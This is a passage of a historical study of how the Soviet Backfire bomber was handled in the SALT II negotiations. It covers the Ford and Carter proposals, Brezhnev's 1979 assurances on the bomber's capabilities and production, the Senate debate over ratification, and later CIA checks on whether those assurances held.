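By the end of the visit, the Soviet position on the aggregate had changed. The State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Ad Hoc Interagency Working Group* (1976) records that Moscow would accept 2,300 "or lower" if the United States accepted its cruise missile limits, but offered only assurances on the Backfire. Cutting the aggregate by 100 would have required the Soviet Union to give up as many weapons as counting 100 Backfires, so the number of weapons lost cannot fully explain its refusal to count the aircraft. Soviet leaders were willing to give up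 weapons in return for limits on American cruise missiles, but not to admit that the Backfire was strategic.

### Deferring the question

The administration next tried to postpone both problems. In a rationale drafted earlier, Rumsfeld's staff had argued that the two governments could agree now on ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, because their main mission was to attack the other side's homeland. Cruise missiles of less than intercontinental range and bombers like the Backfire would need more time, because they also had a role in regional wars.

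In *Note From President Ford to the Soviet Leadership*, sent on 16 February 1976, Ford proposed that the two sides sign a treaty on everything they had settled, including cruise missiles on heavy bombers. A separate interim agreement would last until 1 January 1979. During that time, neither side would deploy sea- or land-based cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometers, though each could test them to 2,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union would not speed up production of the Backfire, improve it, or deploy or operate it for intercontinental missions. The two sides would start negotiating on both weapons at once.

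The offer would not have counted the Backfire toward any ceiling. It was the first formal offer to limit how fast the Soviet Union built the bomber rather than how many it had. Ford told Ikle that the offer was meant to buy time and that he did not think it had much chance.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told Kissinger in January that deferring the Backfire question would be a present to the United States, because it would leave open whether to count an aircraft that should not count at all. In March, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Ford* added objections about cruise missiles. The Soviet Union had agreed to count every missile of a type tested with MIRVs on condition that the two sides also settled the cruise missile question. Ford's note kept the MIRV counting rule but put off most of the cruise missile settlement. It also withdrew an American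 agreement, made in January, to ban longer-range cruise missiles from submarines, and it allowed testing and production to continue, although a ban would be harder to achieve once the missiles existed.

The last objection was strong. Kissinger had recommended his five-year agreement because American cruise missiles would be ready as it ran out, and a shorter pause that allowed testing would have had much the same effect. The deferral was unequal because the Backfire was already in production and the cruise missiles were not. The United States could finish developing them while the Soviet Union promised not to improve its bomber.

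Ford discussed the letter with his advisers on 18 March and said they might have to suspend the talks for 1976. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller thought the flat statement about the Backfire might leave nothing to discuss, according to the Ford Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1976).

### The Backfire for heavy missiles

By the summer, some officials were ready to stop trying to count the Backfire and ask for a more valuable concession instead. The Soviet Union had about 300 heavy ICBMs, the SS-9 and its replacement, the SS-18, which were much larger than any American missile then in silos except the old Titan. With MIRVs, a heavy missile could threaten several American silos within half an hour, while a Backfire would take many hours to arrive and might not be able to return.

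Kissinger presented the exchange to the Council on 30 July 1976. The aggregate would fall to 2,150 by 1982, and the Soviet reductions would include 100 SS-9s. If the Soviets agreed, the United States would drop its demand for a strict numerical limit on the Backfire and accept a letter from Brezhnev about the production program, with assurances that the aircraft would not receive an intercontinental capability. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have to remove about 423 weapons: 225 ICBMs, 128 submarine missiles and 70 bombers. American forces already stood at around 2,150 and would hardly have changed.

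This was close to what the Soviet Union would have had to give up if 400 Backfires had counted, but it did not require Brezhnev to call the aircraft strategic. For the United States, the July plan was also better than counting the Backfire because it let the Americans choose some of the weapons to be reduced. If the Backfire had counted, the Soviet Union would have made that choice itself and would presumably have started with its oldest weapons. But Kissinger thought the Soviets might accept reductions without letting the Americans specify which weapons to reduce.

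General Brown said the Chiefs still wanted to count the Backfire, using cruise missiles as leverage, and preferred to keep the February offer. They had noticed that whenever the talks got difficult, the United States made another concession. Rumsfeld agreed that no single concession mattered much but that together they had used up American leverage. Scowcroft answered that the Soviets had shown no interest in the February offer, so keeping it meant having no agreement. Ford described the choice the same way but ended the meeting without deciding, and no treaty followed that year.

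### Carter's proposals of March 1977

Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 and was willing to set the Backfire and cruise missiles aside to reach a quick agreement. The Soviet leadership was no more receptive than it had been to Ford. In a message from early 1977, the Soviets warned that a treaty without cruise missiles would have the opposite of its intended effect. After Carter wrote to Brezhnev on 4 March, a Soviet official told Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, that the letter left out the Soviet positions on both weapons. The message and a record of Brzezinski's talk with the official are in a collection at the University of Maryland (1977).

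Secretary of State Cyrus Vance took two proposals to Moscow at the end of March. One was another deferral, and the other, the "comprehensive" proposal, would have cut the aggregate to between 1,800 and 2,000 and the number of heavy missiles by about half. It would have left the Backfire out of the aggregate if the Soviet Union accepted measures to keep the plane from becoming an intercontinental bomber.

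The table compares the main proposals, using the forces the Soviet Union declared in 1979 and a projected 400 Backfires. Soviet forces were somewhat larger in 1976, so the figures show the relative burden of each proposal, not what planners in Moscow would have calculated at the time.

| Proposal | Aggregate | Backfires counted in it | Soviet weapons to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| US draft, March 1975 | 2,400 | 400 | 504 |
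| Cut-off date, January 1976 | 2,400 | 280 | 384 |
| 275 Backfires for 25 ships, January 1976 | 2,300 | 0 | 204 |
| Reductions for heavy missiles, July 1976 | 2,150 | 0 | 354 |
| Comprehensive proposal, March 1977 | 1,800–2,000 | 0 | 504–704 |
| Treaty as signed, June 1979 | 2,250 | 0 | 254 |
| Treaty ceiling with Backfires counted | 2,250 | 400 | 654 |

Carter's proposal gave the Soviets most of what they wanted on the Backfire but also required them to remove at least as many weapons as the 1975 draft did. The Soviets rejected both proposals. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Gromyko told Vance in Geneva in May that the proposals would have benefited only the United States.

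Vance then suggested splitting the agreement into a treaty until 1985, a shorter interim agreement, and principles for the next round. Gromyko accepted a treaty and a protocol. The negotiators could use the protocol for temporary limits on sea- and land-based cruise missiles, since the Soviets had refused to leave such limits out. But the Backfire was still on Vance's list of six unsettled issues.

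The table also shows that the treaty was less of a defeat than it appeared for those who wanted the bomber counted. Counting all 131 Backfires of 1979 under the Vladivostok ceiling of 2,400 would have required the Soviet Union to remove 235 weapons. The treaty left the Backfire out but lowered the ceiling, which required the Soviet Union to remove 254. However, counting the Backfire would also have required the Soviet Union to remove another weapon for each new Backfire it built, which the treaty did not.

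### "Count or counter"

Another formula was called "count or counter". Either the Soviet Union would count the Backfire, or the United States could build an equivalent aircraft that also did not count. The formula did not require Moscow to remove any weapons or change its description of the bomber. It also met the complaint that the treaty allowed only one side an uncounted bomber.

The United States had no aircraft comparable to the Backfire in production. The most likely candidate was an enlarged FB-111, which industry proposed after Carter canceled the B-1 in June 1977. Building it would have taken years and a great deal of money, and it would have been less useful than the Backfire because the United States had almost no air defenses, while Soviet air defenses were the densest in the world. To reach Soviet targets and return without refueling, it would probably also have needed bases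 in Europe, which would have made it another forward-based system.

Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, put more value on cruise missiles because, without the B-1, the American bomber force would have to rely on aging B-52s. Schlesinger had told the Council in 1975 that bombers would need cruise missiles to get through Soviet defenses, and the B-1's cancellation made this need more pressing. A B-52 could release its missiles from outside the defended area, and a large number of small, low-flying missiles would be hard to stop. The Heritage Foundation called these missiles the ostensible replacement for the B-1, and complained that the administration was reportedly making concessions on them at Geneva while also being lenient about the Backfire.

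Heritage treated these as two signs of weakness, but Brown had to choose between them. The Soviets had tied their main concessions to cruise missile limits since 1976, so the United States could not expect to get its way on both. With the four bombs apiece that Holloway had assumed, 400 Backfires would carry 1,600. B-52s might well carry more cruise missiles than that, and those missiles were central to American plans for a nuclear war, while the Backfires were not central to Soviet plans. Brown therefore had good reason to use American bargaining power to keep the missiles.

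By the time he finished his study, Croker thought the United States had in effect conceded that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber. He expected later negotiators to find the concession very difficult to reverse.

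## The Soviet assurances of June 1979 and the Senate

The Soviet Union refused to count the Backfire but was willing to make promises about it. Brezhnev and Ford met in Helsinki on 30 July and 2 August 1975, before and after the closing ceremony of a conference on European security. According to Croker, Brezhnev gave Ford his personal word there that the bomber could not be used against the United States. The Americans did not think a spoken promise was enough. Noring, Mabon, Landa and colleagues (1985) report in *United States-Soviet Summits 1972-1979*, a State Department history, that the two meetings brought no real progress on SALT.

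Brezhnev had told Ford that the Backfire could not fly intercontinental missions, but American analysts believed that it could. The written Soviet statement of 1979 had the same weakness, because it also implied that the aircraft lacked intercontinental range.

### The Soviet draft of September 1977

In May 1977, Vance and Gromyko referred every open issue except the Backfire to the delegations in Geneva. Brezhnev did not want his word questioned in the regular talks, so Vance discussed the aircraft with Dobrynin that summer. American officials still hoped to put restrictions in a formal document. On 27 July, Paul Warnke told the House Armed Services Committee that a three-year protocol would limit the bomber, with restrictions on Arctic deployment and on basing tankers with it.

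Gromyko's offer was much looser. On 22 September he read Vance a short text in English, which the Office of the Historian has published. "As a good will gesture," the Soviet Union informed the United States that its medium-range bomber had a combat radius of 2,200 kilometers. It said it did not intend to make the aircraft intercontinental. It would not increase the radius enough to reach American territory, and did not intend to give the bomber that reach by other means, such as in-flight refueling. It also would not build the bomber faster than it already was.

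Carter met Gromyko the next day. According to the Soviet notes, *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977), Carter said he understood that the Soviet side would guarantee a range of no more than 2,200 kilometers. But the draft Gromyko had offered gave 2,200 kilometers as the existing radius, not the range, and did not promise to stay at that figure. The slip may have been Carter's, the note-taker's or the translator's. Carter also asked for the current production rate, and Gromyko replied that American experts already had the information.

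### Bargaining over the wording

The American side listed twelve assurances it wanted. Vance reportedly found them "so ridiculous" that he would not discuss them himself. He left Leslie Gelb, head of the State Department's Politico-Military Bureau, to work them out with Alexander Bessmertnykh, one of Gromyko's subordinates.

In Moscow in April 1978, Vance asked for a constant production rate, a ban on forward basing and restrictions on training. He did not press for a ban on improving the bomber's range and payload, because he was not sure the United States could verify one. Gromyko rejected parts of this shorter list too.

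Vance reported to Washington on 20 April that "this was hard going indeed." The Soviets would not go beyond their goodwill statement. When they read it out again, they said they were giving the assurance about production only "as a matter of information." They insisted that the phrase had been in the September draft, but Vance could not find it in the American records. The phrase would have made the production clause closer to a statement of information than a promise.

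Vance got the Soviets to agree that the United States could respond to their statement by saying it was signing SALT II partly in reliance on those assurances. The Soviets understood that Congress would see the exchange. Gromyko still refused to name a production rate, but he suggested that the Americans state one and said the Soviet side would not contradict it.

In October 1978 the Soviets informally gave Vance a new text, which the State Department's *U.S. Oral Message to the Soviet Leadership* quotes in full. Brezhnev delivered it almost word for word eight months later. The Soviets had dropped the references to goodwill and to information, as well as the radius of 2,200 kilometers. But they had not put in writing everything the Carter administration thought it needed to protect the treaty in the Senate, and they would not confirm the production rate.

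The American message that Vance gave Dobrynin on 2 February 1979 set out how the two sides would handle the production figure. The United States would state that production would not exceed 30 aircraft a year while the treaty lasted. In the message, it welcomed Soviet willingness to confirm "at the highest level" that the current rate did not exceed 30 and would not rise. In the next sentence, however, it asked the Soviet side to make clear that it would not contradict the figure. Since declining to contradict a figure is different from confirming it, each government could expect the response it preferred.

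### "Thirty" at Vienna

Vance and Dobrynin met about 25 times between January and late May to settle the treaty's remaining issues, including the Backfire. Carter therefore arrived in Vienna in mid-June believing the matter was closed.

On 16 June, Brezhnev read the statement aloud. Carter replied with his own prepared statement and asked Brezhnev to confirm that the current production rate was 30 a year. Gromyko refused to answer. His refusal was consistent with the formula he had proposed in Moscow, under which the Americans would supply a number and the Soviets would stay silent, but the Americans believed they had since obtained more than that.

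In Croker's account, the argument ran into the next day. Carter pounded the table and said that he had come in good faith and that reneging on the arrangement would endanger the summit. Vance and Gromyko exchanged sharp words. Finally Brezhnev threw up his hands, said for the record that the current production rate was 30 a year, and added, "Another Soviet concession!"

Carter declared that the United States was entering into SALT II on the basis of the Soviet commitments, and that it considered Soviet compliance with them essential to the obligations under the treaty. In the version reproduced by The American Presidency Project, Brezhnev's written statement is followed by one sentence recording that he confirmed the limit of 30 aircraft a year and another recording Carter's declaration. Only Vance's name appears at the bottom. The limit of 30, the most important number, therefore appears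 in an American record of what Brezhnev had said rather than in the Soviet text.

### What each clause restrained

The table compares the draft with the final statement.

| Subject | Draft, September 1977 | Statement, June 1979 | What the United States could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Medium-range bomber with a radius of 2,200 km | Medium-range bomber, no figure | The airframe, from which analysts estimated range |
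| Intercontinental capability | No intention to provide it | Unchanged | Longer training flights, moves to northern bases |
| Radius | No increase that would let it strike the United States | Unchanged in substance | Changes to the wings, air intakes or fuselage |
| Refueling | No intention to use it to provide that capability | Unchanged in substance | Probes, tankers and refueling practice |
| Production | No increase over the present rate | Unchanged, with 30 a year confirmed orally | The number of aircraft at the factory, test centers and bases |

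The Soviet side used "will not" in its assurances on radius and production, but only "does not intend" in those on intercontinental capability and refueling. The second wording was weaker, because a government can change its intentions without having lied about them. The treaty uses neither form for its main limits, which each party "undertakes" to keep.

The clause on intercontinental capability was the broadest and the hardest to test. Neither the statement nor the treaty defined an intercontinental distance for a bomber, and the clause did not specify whether the aircraft had to be able to return. The Soviets took it to mean that the Backfire was a medium bomber and would remain one. Most American analysts thought the Backfire already had at least a marginal ability to attack the United States, so to them the Soviet Union was promising not to add a capability that the bomber had gained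 years earlier.

The radius clause prohibited only an increase that would enable the Backfire to strike American territory. The draft gave a radius of 2,200 kilometers, which analysts could have used as a starting point, but the CIA's estimate was much higher, at 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles, or about 3,400 to 3,900 kilometers. The draft's figure might have been accurate for a flight made partly at low altitude or above the speed of sound, but the draft named no flight profile. If the United States had accepted the figure as a limit, its own analysts would have had to conclude that the bomber exceeded it from the start.

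The draft's figure, a radius of 2,200 kilometers, was awkward for the Soviet side as well, because a Backfire with that radius could already strike U.S. territory. From the base at Anadyr, it could bomb Anchorage, about 1,670 kilometers away, and return. Both governments thus had a reason to leave the number out.

Without it, the two sides had no agreed baseline for measuring an increase. If Soviet officials disregarded Alaska, as their position seemed to require, and considered only return flights, the radius could have grown by 80 percent, from 2,200 kilometers to the roughly 3,960 kilometers between Anadyr and Seattle, before a bomber based at Anadyr could attack Seattle and return. The American view was that the aircraft could already reach the United States. On that view, no further increase would "enable" it to do so, and the clause forbade either every significant improvement or nothing.

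Satellites were of limited help. According to the CIA study of Backfire production, interpreters first saw a new model, the Backfire C, in August 1977, a month before Gromyko read out his draft. They could see its different air intakes and nose, but its range would have been as open to argument as the Backfire B's.

The refueling clause allowed the Soviet Union to keep the probes on its bombers and to refuel them for naval or other missions. Refueling practice for those missions would also have helped crews prepare for an attack on New York, so analysts would have had to judge the purpose of the practice from the size of the tanker force and the pattern of training.

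The statement omitted much of what the Americans had wanted. It did not mention Arctic bases or training. It also did not mention payload, so the Soviet Union could have made the bomber carry more weapons over the same distance.

The treaty closed one gap in the statement by applying its limits to any Backfire equipped with long-range cruise missiles. In the autumn of 1978, the United States had still wanted to exempt missiles with conventional warheads. In November, Zbigniew Brzezinski asked whether a Backfire carrying supposedly conventional missiles would escape the limits. The United States could not have been sure that the warheads were not nuclear. Carter dropped the exemption, and the message of February 1979 confirmed that the treaty's limits would cover aircraft carrying either kind of missile. The United States had to accept the same rule for its own conventional cruise missiles.

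The production clause was the strongest of the assurances. It contained a promise, and Brezhnev's confirmation gave it a number that photo interpreters could compare with the aircraft they saw. It also did not depend on agreement about the bomber's range or mission. If the Soviet Union had 131 Backfires in the summer of 1979 and built 30 a year until the treaty expired at the end of 1985, it would have about 325, less any that it lost or retired. The clause therefore came close to the numerical limit on the force that the Soviet Union had refused for four years.

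The limit of 30 a year was not especially strict, however. The CIA study counts 16 new Backfires in the year to July 1977, 31 in the following year and 22 in the year to July 1979. By those counts, Brezhnev promised not to raise the present rate but confirmed a ceiling more than a third above the latest year's output. The interpreters thought that the factory had slowed down while it retooled for the Backfire C, so 30 may have been a fair figure for normal production. American officials may also have had somewhat different counts in 1979. Still, "30 a year" was easier to check than "the present rate", which could have meant 16, 22 or 31, depending on the period chosen.

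### Whether the statement was binding

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June 1979, and the Foreign Relations Committee began by asking what kind of document the Backfire statement was. Many of the senators were lawyers, and Croker thought they were more comfortable with this question than with aerodynamics. The text they had was in English and had no Russian signature. Many of them thought it had no practical legal meaning and was worse than no commitment.

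The State Department considered the statement a valid contract that bound the Soviet Union. The history of the talks gave this view some support. The Soviets had known since April 1978 that the United States would sign partly in reliance on their assurance, and they had accepted an American reply saying so, which Carter then made at the summit. International law did not require a signature. In 1974, in cases about French nuclear tests, the International Court of Justice had ruled that a state can bind itself through a public statement if it intends to take on a legal obligation.

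The argument was weakest on Soviet intention. Gromyko had called the draft a gesture of goodwill, and in April 1978 Soviet negotiators had tried to present the production promise as only information. They later dropped both phrases, which suggests that they accepted a firmer commitment, but they kept the statement out of the treaty.

The meaning of the assurances was a separate problem. According to a letter the White House sent the committee on 15 August, Carter had made clear in Vienna that any significant improvement in the Backfire's range or payload would be inconsistent with them. The Soviets replied that American interpretations of their statement did not bind them, though they did not refuse to be bound by the statement itself. Carter's reading covered payload, which the Soviet text did not mention, and turned a limited promise about radius into a general ban on significant upgrades.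 The Soviets could therefore have violated Carter's reading while keeping the promise as they understood it.

The senators were cautious because of their experience with SALT I. During those talks, the United States had issued unilateral statements about what the agreements meant, and the Soviets had taken advantage of not having agreed to those statements. Frank Church, the committee's chairman, therefore asked for every such statement from the SALT II talks.

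Some officials thought the legal question made little practical difference. In Croker's summary of the State Department's position, the United States had insisted on a limit of 30 aircraft a year and would abandon the treaty if the Soviets exceeded it, whether or not they agreed that this was sufficient cause. Article XIX allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Carter's declaration would have helped a president argue that a broken promise about the Backfire was such an event.

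But this threat was better suited to a large violation than to a small one. Senator Carl Levin of Michigan, who supported the treaty, wondered whether building 31 or 32 aircraft in a year would justify ending it. He and Senator James Exon of Nebraska proposed attaching a Russian text of the statement to the ratification documents, so that the Soviet Union could acknowledge the statement publicly in a forum of its choice, perhaps its parliament.

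### The Foreign Relations Committee's conditions

The committee sorted its conditions into three categories by how far they would involve the Soviet Union. A Category I condition needed no formal notice to the Soviet Union. The United States would formally communicate a Category II condition but would not ask for agreement. A Category III condition required explicit Soviet agreement before the treaty could take effect. Conditions in all three categories would have bound the American president equally.

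In its report of 19 November 1979, the committee put its reservation on the Backfire statement in Category III, which meant the Soviet Union would have to agree explicitly that Brezhnev's statements were legally binding. The reservation did not change their wording, so Moscow could accept it fairly easily if the assurances were sincere.

The committee adopted a Category II understanding that would have notified the Soviet Union that a significant increase in the Backfire's range or payload would be inconsistent with the statement and would justify American withdrawal. Some members had wanted to make this a Category III reservation as well, but the committee refused. Such a reservation would have required the Soviets to accept the interpretation they had rejected in Vienna, and would probably have reopened the negotiation.

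Together, the two conditions would have bound the Soviet Union to the statement but not to the American view of what it meant. This hardly mattered for the production rate, because the figure of 30 a year was unambiguous. The dispute over range would have remained unresolved, though the United States would have given a clear warning of what it would do.

The committee also adopted a Category I understanding that, in the next round of talks, the United States would accept no limits on its theater nuclear weapons unless the Soviet Union accepted appropriate limits on its own. This was meant to reassure the European allies, who feared that the superpowers would bargain away weapons Europe depended on. The Backfire assurances concerned only attacks on the United States, so they had done nothing for the allies.

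### Three-fourths of a bomber

The committee rejected an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three-fourths of a strategic delivery vehicle and each FB-111 as one-half. A fractional count is appealing for a dual-role system because negotiators can agree on how strategic the aircraft is without having to classify it as strategic or not. The amendment was also more consistent than the Joint Chiefs' position, because it counted the FB-111 too.

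The amendment would have added 98 to the Soviet total for the 131 Backfires in service. This would have raised the number of weapons the Soviet Union had to remove to reach the ceiling of 2,250 from 254 to 352. The 75 or so FB-111s would have added 38 to the American total and raised the required American reduction from 33 to 71. At 30 new Backfires a year, the Soviet Union would also have had to give up 22 or 23 more weapons annually.

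The fractions were open to argument. The Backfire was larger, which supports a higher value, but the FB-111 had the tankers and the strategic mission that the Backfire lacked, so a Soviet negotiator could reasonably have asked to reverse the two values.

Agreement on fractions would not have solved the main problem. The Soviet Union had refused to let any Backfire count, even when the proposed limit would have required no sacrifice from it. Counting the bomber as three-fourths of a strategic weapon would still have classified it as strategic. The committee concluded that the Soviets would firmly reject any proposal to include all or part of the force, or to add restrictions beyond those they had already accepted.

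Croker calls this a "killer" amendment, one that would have caused the Soviets to reject the treaty. The White House was willing to accept reservations and understandings, but it relied on the Senate's party leaders, Robert Byrd and Howard Baker, to steer their colleagues away from such amendments.

The committee rejected the amendment even though it found that the Backfire, mainly a theater weapon, had enough intercontinental capability to be considered a heavy bomber. It also warned against offering American forward-based systems in exchange for counting the bomber. The committee thought the United States could probably detect a large effort to prepare the force for attacks on America, improve it, or speed up production. But it could not dismiss the possibility that Soviet plans kept some Backfires in reserve for a later strike.

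### "An assurance that does not assure"

The Senate Armed Services Committee, where Henry Jackson was influential, took a much harsher view. It customarily left reports on treaties to the Foreign Relations Committee, but this time it voted ten to none to issue its own. Seven members voted "present" because they objected to the report, and they had still not submitted their additional views when Croker wrote in 1980. The draft that circulated in the Senate therefore represented the views of the treaty's critics.

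The draft's main charge was that the Soviet statement, which it called "an assurance that does not assure," promised not to give the Backfire capabilities that the United States knew the bomber already had. The draft concluded that the statement was false and that the American public should not have to accept it.

The critics also attacked the Foreign Relations Committee's remedy. They argued that the problem was the content of the Soviet statement, so writing it into the treaty or raising its legal status would mislead the public into thinking the problem had been solved. They complained that the administration had once expected an exchange of letters signed by both leaders, with a standing comparable to the treaty's, and had settled for less each time the Soviets refused. They believed that the Soviet program could continue much as it would have without a treaty, and that the Backfire force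 could reach nearly 400 aircraft by 1985.

If one-way flights counted, the charge of falsehood was largely correct, even on the CIA's lower estimate of the range. Croker adds that the promise about refueling looked odd for an aircraft that had carried a refueling probe since its first production version. The statement did not define "operating" at a distance. A defender could reasonably read it to mean routinely flying out and back, which the Backfire could not do against most of the United States but could do against Alaska.

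The treaty's supporters on the Foreign Relations Committee tended to avoid the subject except for its legal side. Officials and senators elsewhere pointed to what the United States had gained. The State Department called the production limit a significant concession. The Joint Chiefs still thought the Backfire should count, but they considered the limit of 30 a year the most important constraint the United States had obtained. They also noted that the United States remained free to build an equivalent bomber, though hardly anyone in Washington wanted one. Levin thought voters might see the assurances as an advantage if told that they restrained only the Soviet side.

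The critics had a good case against the clauses on capability and radius, but the production limit did not depend on those clauses being true. Their forecast of nearly 400 bombers also fits poorly with that limit. Starting from the 131 that interpreters counted in 1979, the Soviet Union would have had to build about 41 a year to reach 400 by the end of 1985. A panel of the House Armed Services Committee, writing while the assurances were still under negotiation, had noted that the Soviets were greatly expanding their capacity to build the bomber. That expansion made a production limit more valuable, but the panel drew the opposite conclusion and dismissed peacetime assurances altogether.

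The House panel, which had no vote on the treaty, thought the Backfire met any reasonable definition of a strategic delivery vehicle and should count toward the treaty's aggregate limit. It also believed the Soviets could improve the bomber significantly without American satellites detecting the change. The Foreign Relations Committee, looking at the same evidence, thought the United States would probably detect an upgrade. Both could be right about different changes, since a longer fuselage would show in a photograph but a more efficient engine inside the same airframe might not.

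### Why the Senate never voted

SALT II needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 opponents could defeat it if all 100 senators voted. The Foreign Relations Committee reported it favorably in November 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty.

Noring and colleagues connect the delay with the invasion of Afghanistan, which they say ended all hope of better relations with the Soviet Union. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* gives the same explanation. But Croker, who was at the State Department at the time, wrote that Carter had the treaty moved to the bottom of the Senate's calendar because it lacked the votes, not because of Afghanistan or the earlier quarrel over Soviet troops in Cuba.

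The explanations are compatible. The treaty was probably short of votes before the invasion, and afterward Carter had no realistic way to win them. Because the Senate never voted on the treaty, nobody can show that it would have failed had the invasion not happened.

The Backfire contributed to the shortage of votes, though probably not as a decisive military issue. Charles Duncan, the deputy secretary of defense, had worried in 1977 about the reaction in Congress, "where people understood airplanes," and he proved right. Most of the treaty concerned matters such as missile weights and the coding of test signals, which senators could not easily explain at home. It was easier to explain that a bomber able to reach Chicago did not count toward the treaty's limits. Croker writes that senators looking for a public reason to vote no found one in the Backfire, and that it became a symbol of opposition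 to SALT.

Leaving the Backfire out of the treaty's limits was hard to defend. Foreign Relations Committee staff admitted that a senator would struggle to vote against counting an aircraft that everyone agreed could bomb the United States. It was true that the Soviets would never accept counting it, but that argument would not persuade voters. Some people around the Armed Services Committee thought the administration "blew it" in Vienna, because the public argument over the production rate drew attention to one of the treaty's weakest points.

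The senators whose views Croker describes in most detail did not make the bomber their deciding issue. Levin disliked the arrangement but was ready to vote for the treaty. Sam Nunn of Georgia, whose vote many considered crucial, thought the Backfire was an excellent naval and theater weapon that would be wasted on an attack against America. He wanted the administration to commit to raising defense spending by about 5 percent a year. Jackson had told Carter in a memorandum in early 1977 that he wanted the Backfire counted "pure and simple", but he also objected to the treaty's terms on cruise missiles and warheads, so counting the bomber would probably not have won him over.

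The Senate did not approve the treaty, so the United States never presented the reservation to Moscow as a condition of ratification. The Soviet government therefore never had to say whether it considered Brezhnev's statements legally binding.

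## Whether the assurances held

SALT II never came into force, but both governments said they would observe it, so American intelligence kept checking whether the Soviet Union was keeping its promises about the Backfire. Up to 1983, the Soviet Union stayed within one aircraft a year of the production limit. It also apparently gave up refueling equipment that the 1979 statement had let it keep. The Reagan administration accused it of breaking the promise about range, but the accusation depended on a strained reading of the text.

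### Thirty aircraft a year

By 1983, some American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was building more than 30 Backfires a year. The CIA studied Backfire production to try to settle the question. The photo interpreters did not try to watch each new bomber leave the factory at Kazan, because good photographs were much scarcer outside the summer months and a bomber could easily have left between two of them.

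Instead, they counted the Backfires each year, using photographs taken between 15 June and 15 July. They counted every aircraft at the factory, two flight test centers, two training bases, seven operational airfields and a repair base, then added the few on display or in pieces elsewhere. The difference between one summer's total and the next gave the year's production. The numbers at the factory, test centers and training bases stayed roughly constant, so most of the increase was at the operational airfields.

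| Year to mid-July | Backfire B | Backfire C | Built that year | Total built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 131 |
| 1980 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 161 |
| 1981 | 23 | 8 | 31 | 192 |
| 1982 | 23 | 8 | 31 | 223 |
| 1983 | 13 | 17 | 30 | 253 |

In the four years after Brezhnev's statement, the Soviet Union built 122 Backfires, an average of 30.5 a year. The Space Review gives 30.5 as the output of the last year alone, but the interpreters counted 30 that year. They were highly confident that the factory had built at least 30 every year, and did not believe it had built more than 31 in any year.

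In two of the four years, production exceeded the limit by one aircraft. This was the kind of small violation that Senator Levin had worried about in 1979, but a difference of one aircraft was within the uncertainty of the method. The census left out airframes built for structural tests and would have missed any bomber that crashed before its first summer, but the 1983 total probably included at least six bombers at Kazan that still had no engines. Brezhnev also had not said when a year began.

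A list of alleged Soviet violations in the Congressional Record put Backfire production at 32 to 36 a year. At that rate, the Soviets would have built 6 to 22 more Backfires over four years than the interpreters found. Crashes and test airframes might explain a gap of six, but 22 more bombers would have been hard to overlook.

Team B's forecast of perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984 was much further off. The factory would have had to build about 60 a year to meet it, twice its actual rate. The Space Review gives the actual number in 1984 as 235. That fits the number in service but cannot be the total built, because the interpreters had already counted 253 the summer before. In July 1983 about 210 Backfires were at operational, training and repair bases, and another year's production would have brought that close to 235. Total production was still just under 500 when it ended in 1993.

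It is harder to tell whether the promise held production down. Annual output varied between 16 and 31 bombers in the three years before the statement, then stayed at 30 or 31 for four years, as if the factory were working to a fixed number. But the earlier average was only 23, so the Soviet Union raised production by about a third after promising not to, while keeping almost exactly to the figure Carter had asked Brezhnev to confirm.

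Later production estimates suggest that the limit made little difference. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), an interagency paper for a session of the Standing Consultative Commission, estimates production at about 28 a year in 1984 and early 1985, give or take several aircraft. In July 1986 a British defence minister told Parliament that the rate was about 30, according to Hansard (1986), the parliamentary record.

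SALT II's intended term ended in December 1985, and the United States stopped observing its limits in 1986. If the Soviet promise to build no more than 30 Backfires a year had been holding production back, output should have risen after that. But the Soviet Union had built about 310 Backfires by mid-1985 and built fewer than 190 more. Even if the factory had finished all of these before the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it would have averaged no more than 29 a year. Thirty a year was probably close to what Soviet planners wanted anyway. The Kazan factory was also starting to build the Blackjack, a much larger heavy bomber, which would have competed for workers and floor space.

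In July 1983 the Backfires were still split almost evenly between the two services, as they had been in 1979, with 106 in Long Range Aviation and 102 in the navy. No promise required this split, so it is independent evidence that the naval role was as important as American analysts had thought. But all the new Backfire Cs that had reached a base had gone to Long Range Aviation.

### The refueling probes

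Early Backfires carried refueling probes, but in the spring of 1985 Soviet representatives told the Americans that the aircraft had no refueling equipment. American intelligence largely agreed. According to the CIA paper, most of the evidence weighed against a working ability to refuel in flight, although it seemed prudent to assume that the Backfire C had been designed to allow for that ability.

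Accounts differ on which agreement led the Soviet Union to remove the refueling probes. The Space Review links the removal to "a later arms control agreement" and also says the two sides left the Backfire uncounted provided it had no refueling equipment. The 1979 statement contained no such condition. But the probes were apparently gone by 1985, six years before the next strategic arms treaty, so SALT II is the more likely cause.

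The removal of the Backfire's refueling probes is the best evidence that the assurances changed Soviet behavior. Without the dispute over SALT, Soviet planners would have had little reason to give up equipment that was also useful on naval missions. They did not give up much, though, because they had few tankers and mechanics could put the probes back on.

The promise about radius did not stop the Soviet Union from improving the aircraft. According to later accounts, the Backfire C, which had new engines, had about a third more range than the Backfire B. This increase was inconsistent with Carter's interpretation of the assurances, but not necessarily with the Soviet text. The Soviet Union had been testing the Backfire C since 1977, so it had planned the improvement before making the promise.

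### The Arctic deployments

The Reagan administration's first compliance report to Congress, in January 1984, covered seven matters, but the Backfire was not among them (Reagan Library, 1984). The bomber did appear in the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret directive that President Reagan issued in February 1985. The public version of the findings left out any issue that the United States had not yet raised with the Soviet Union, so the judgments on the Backfire went to Congress in a classified report.

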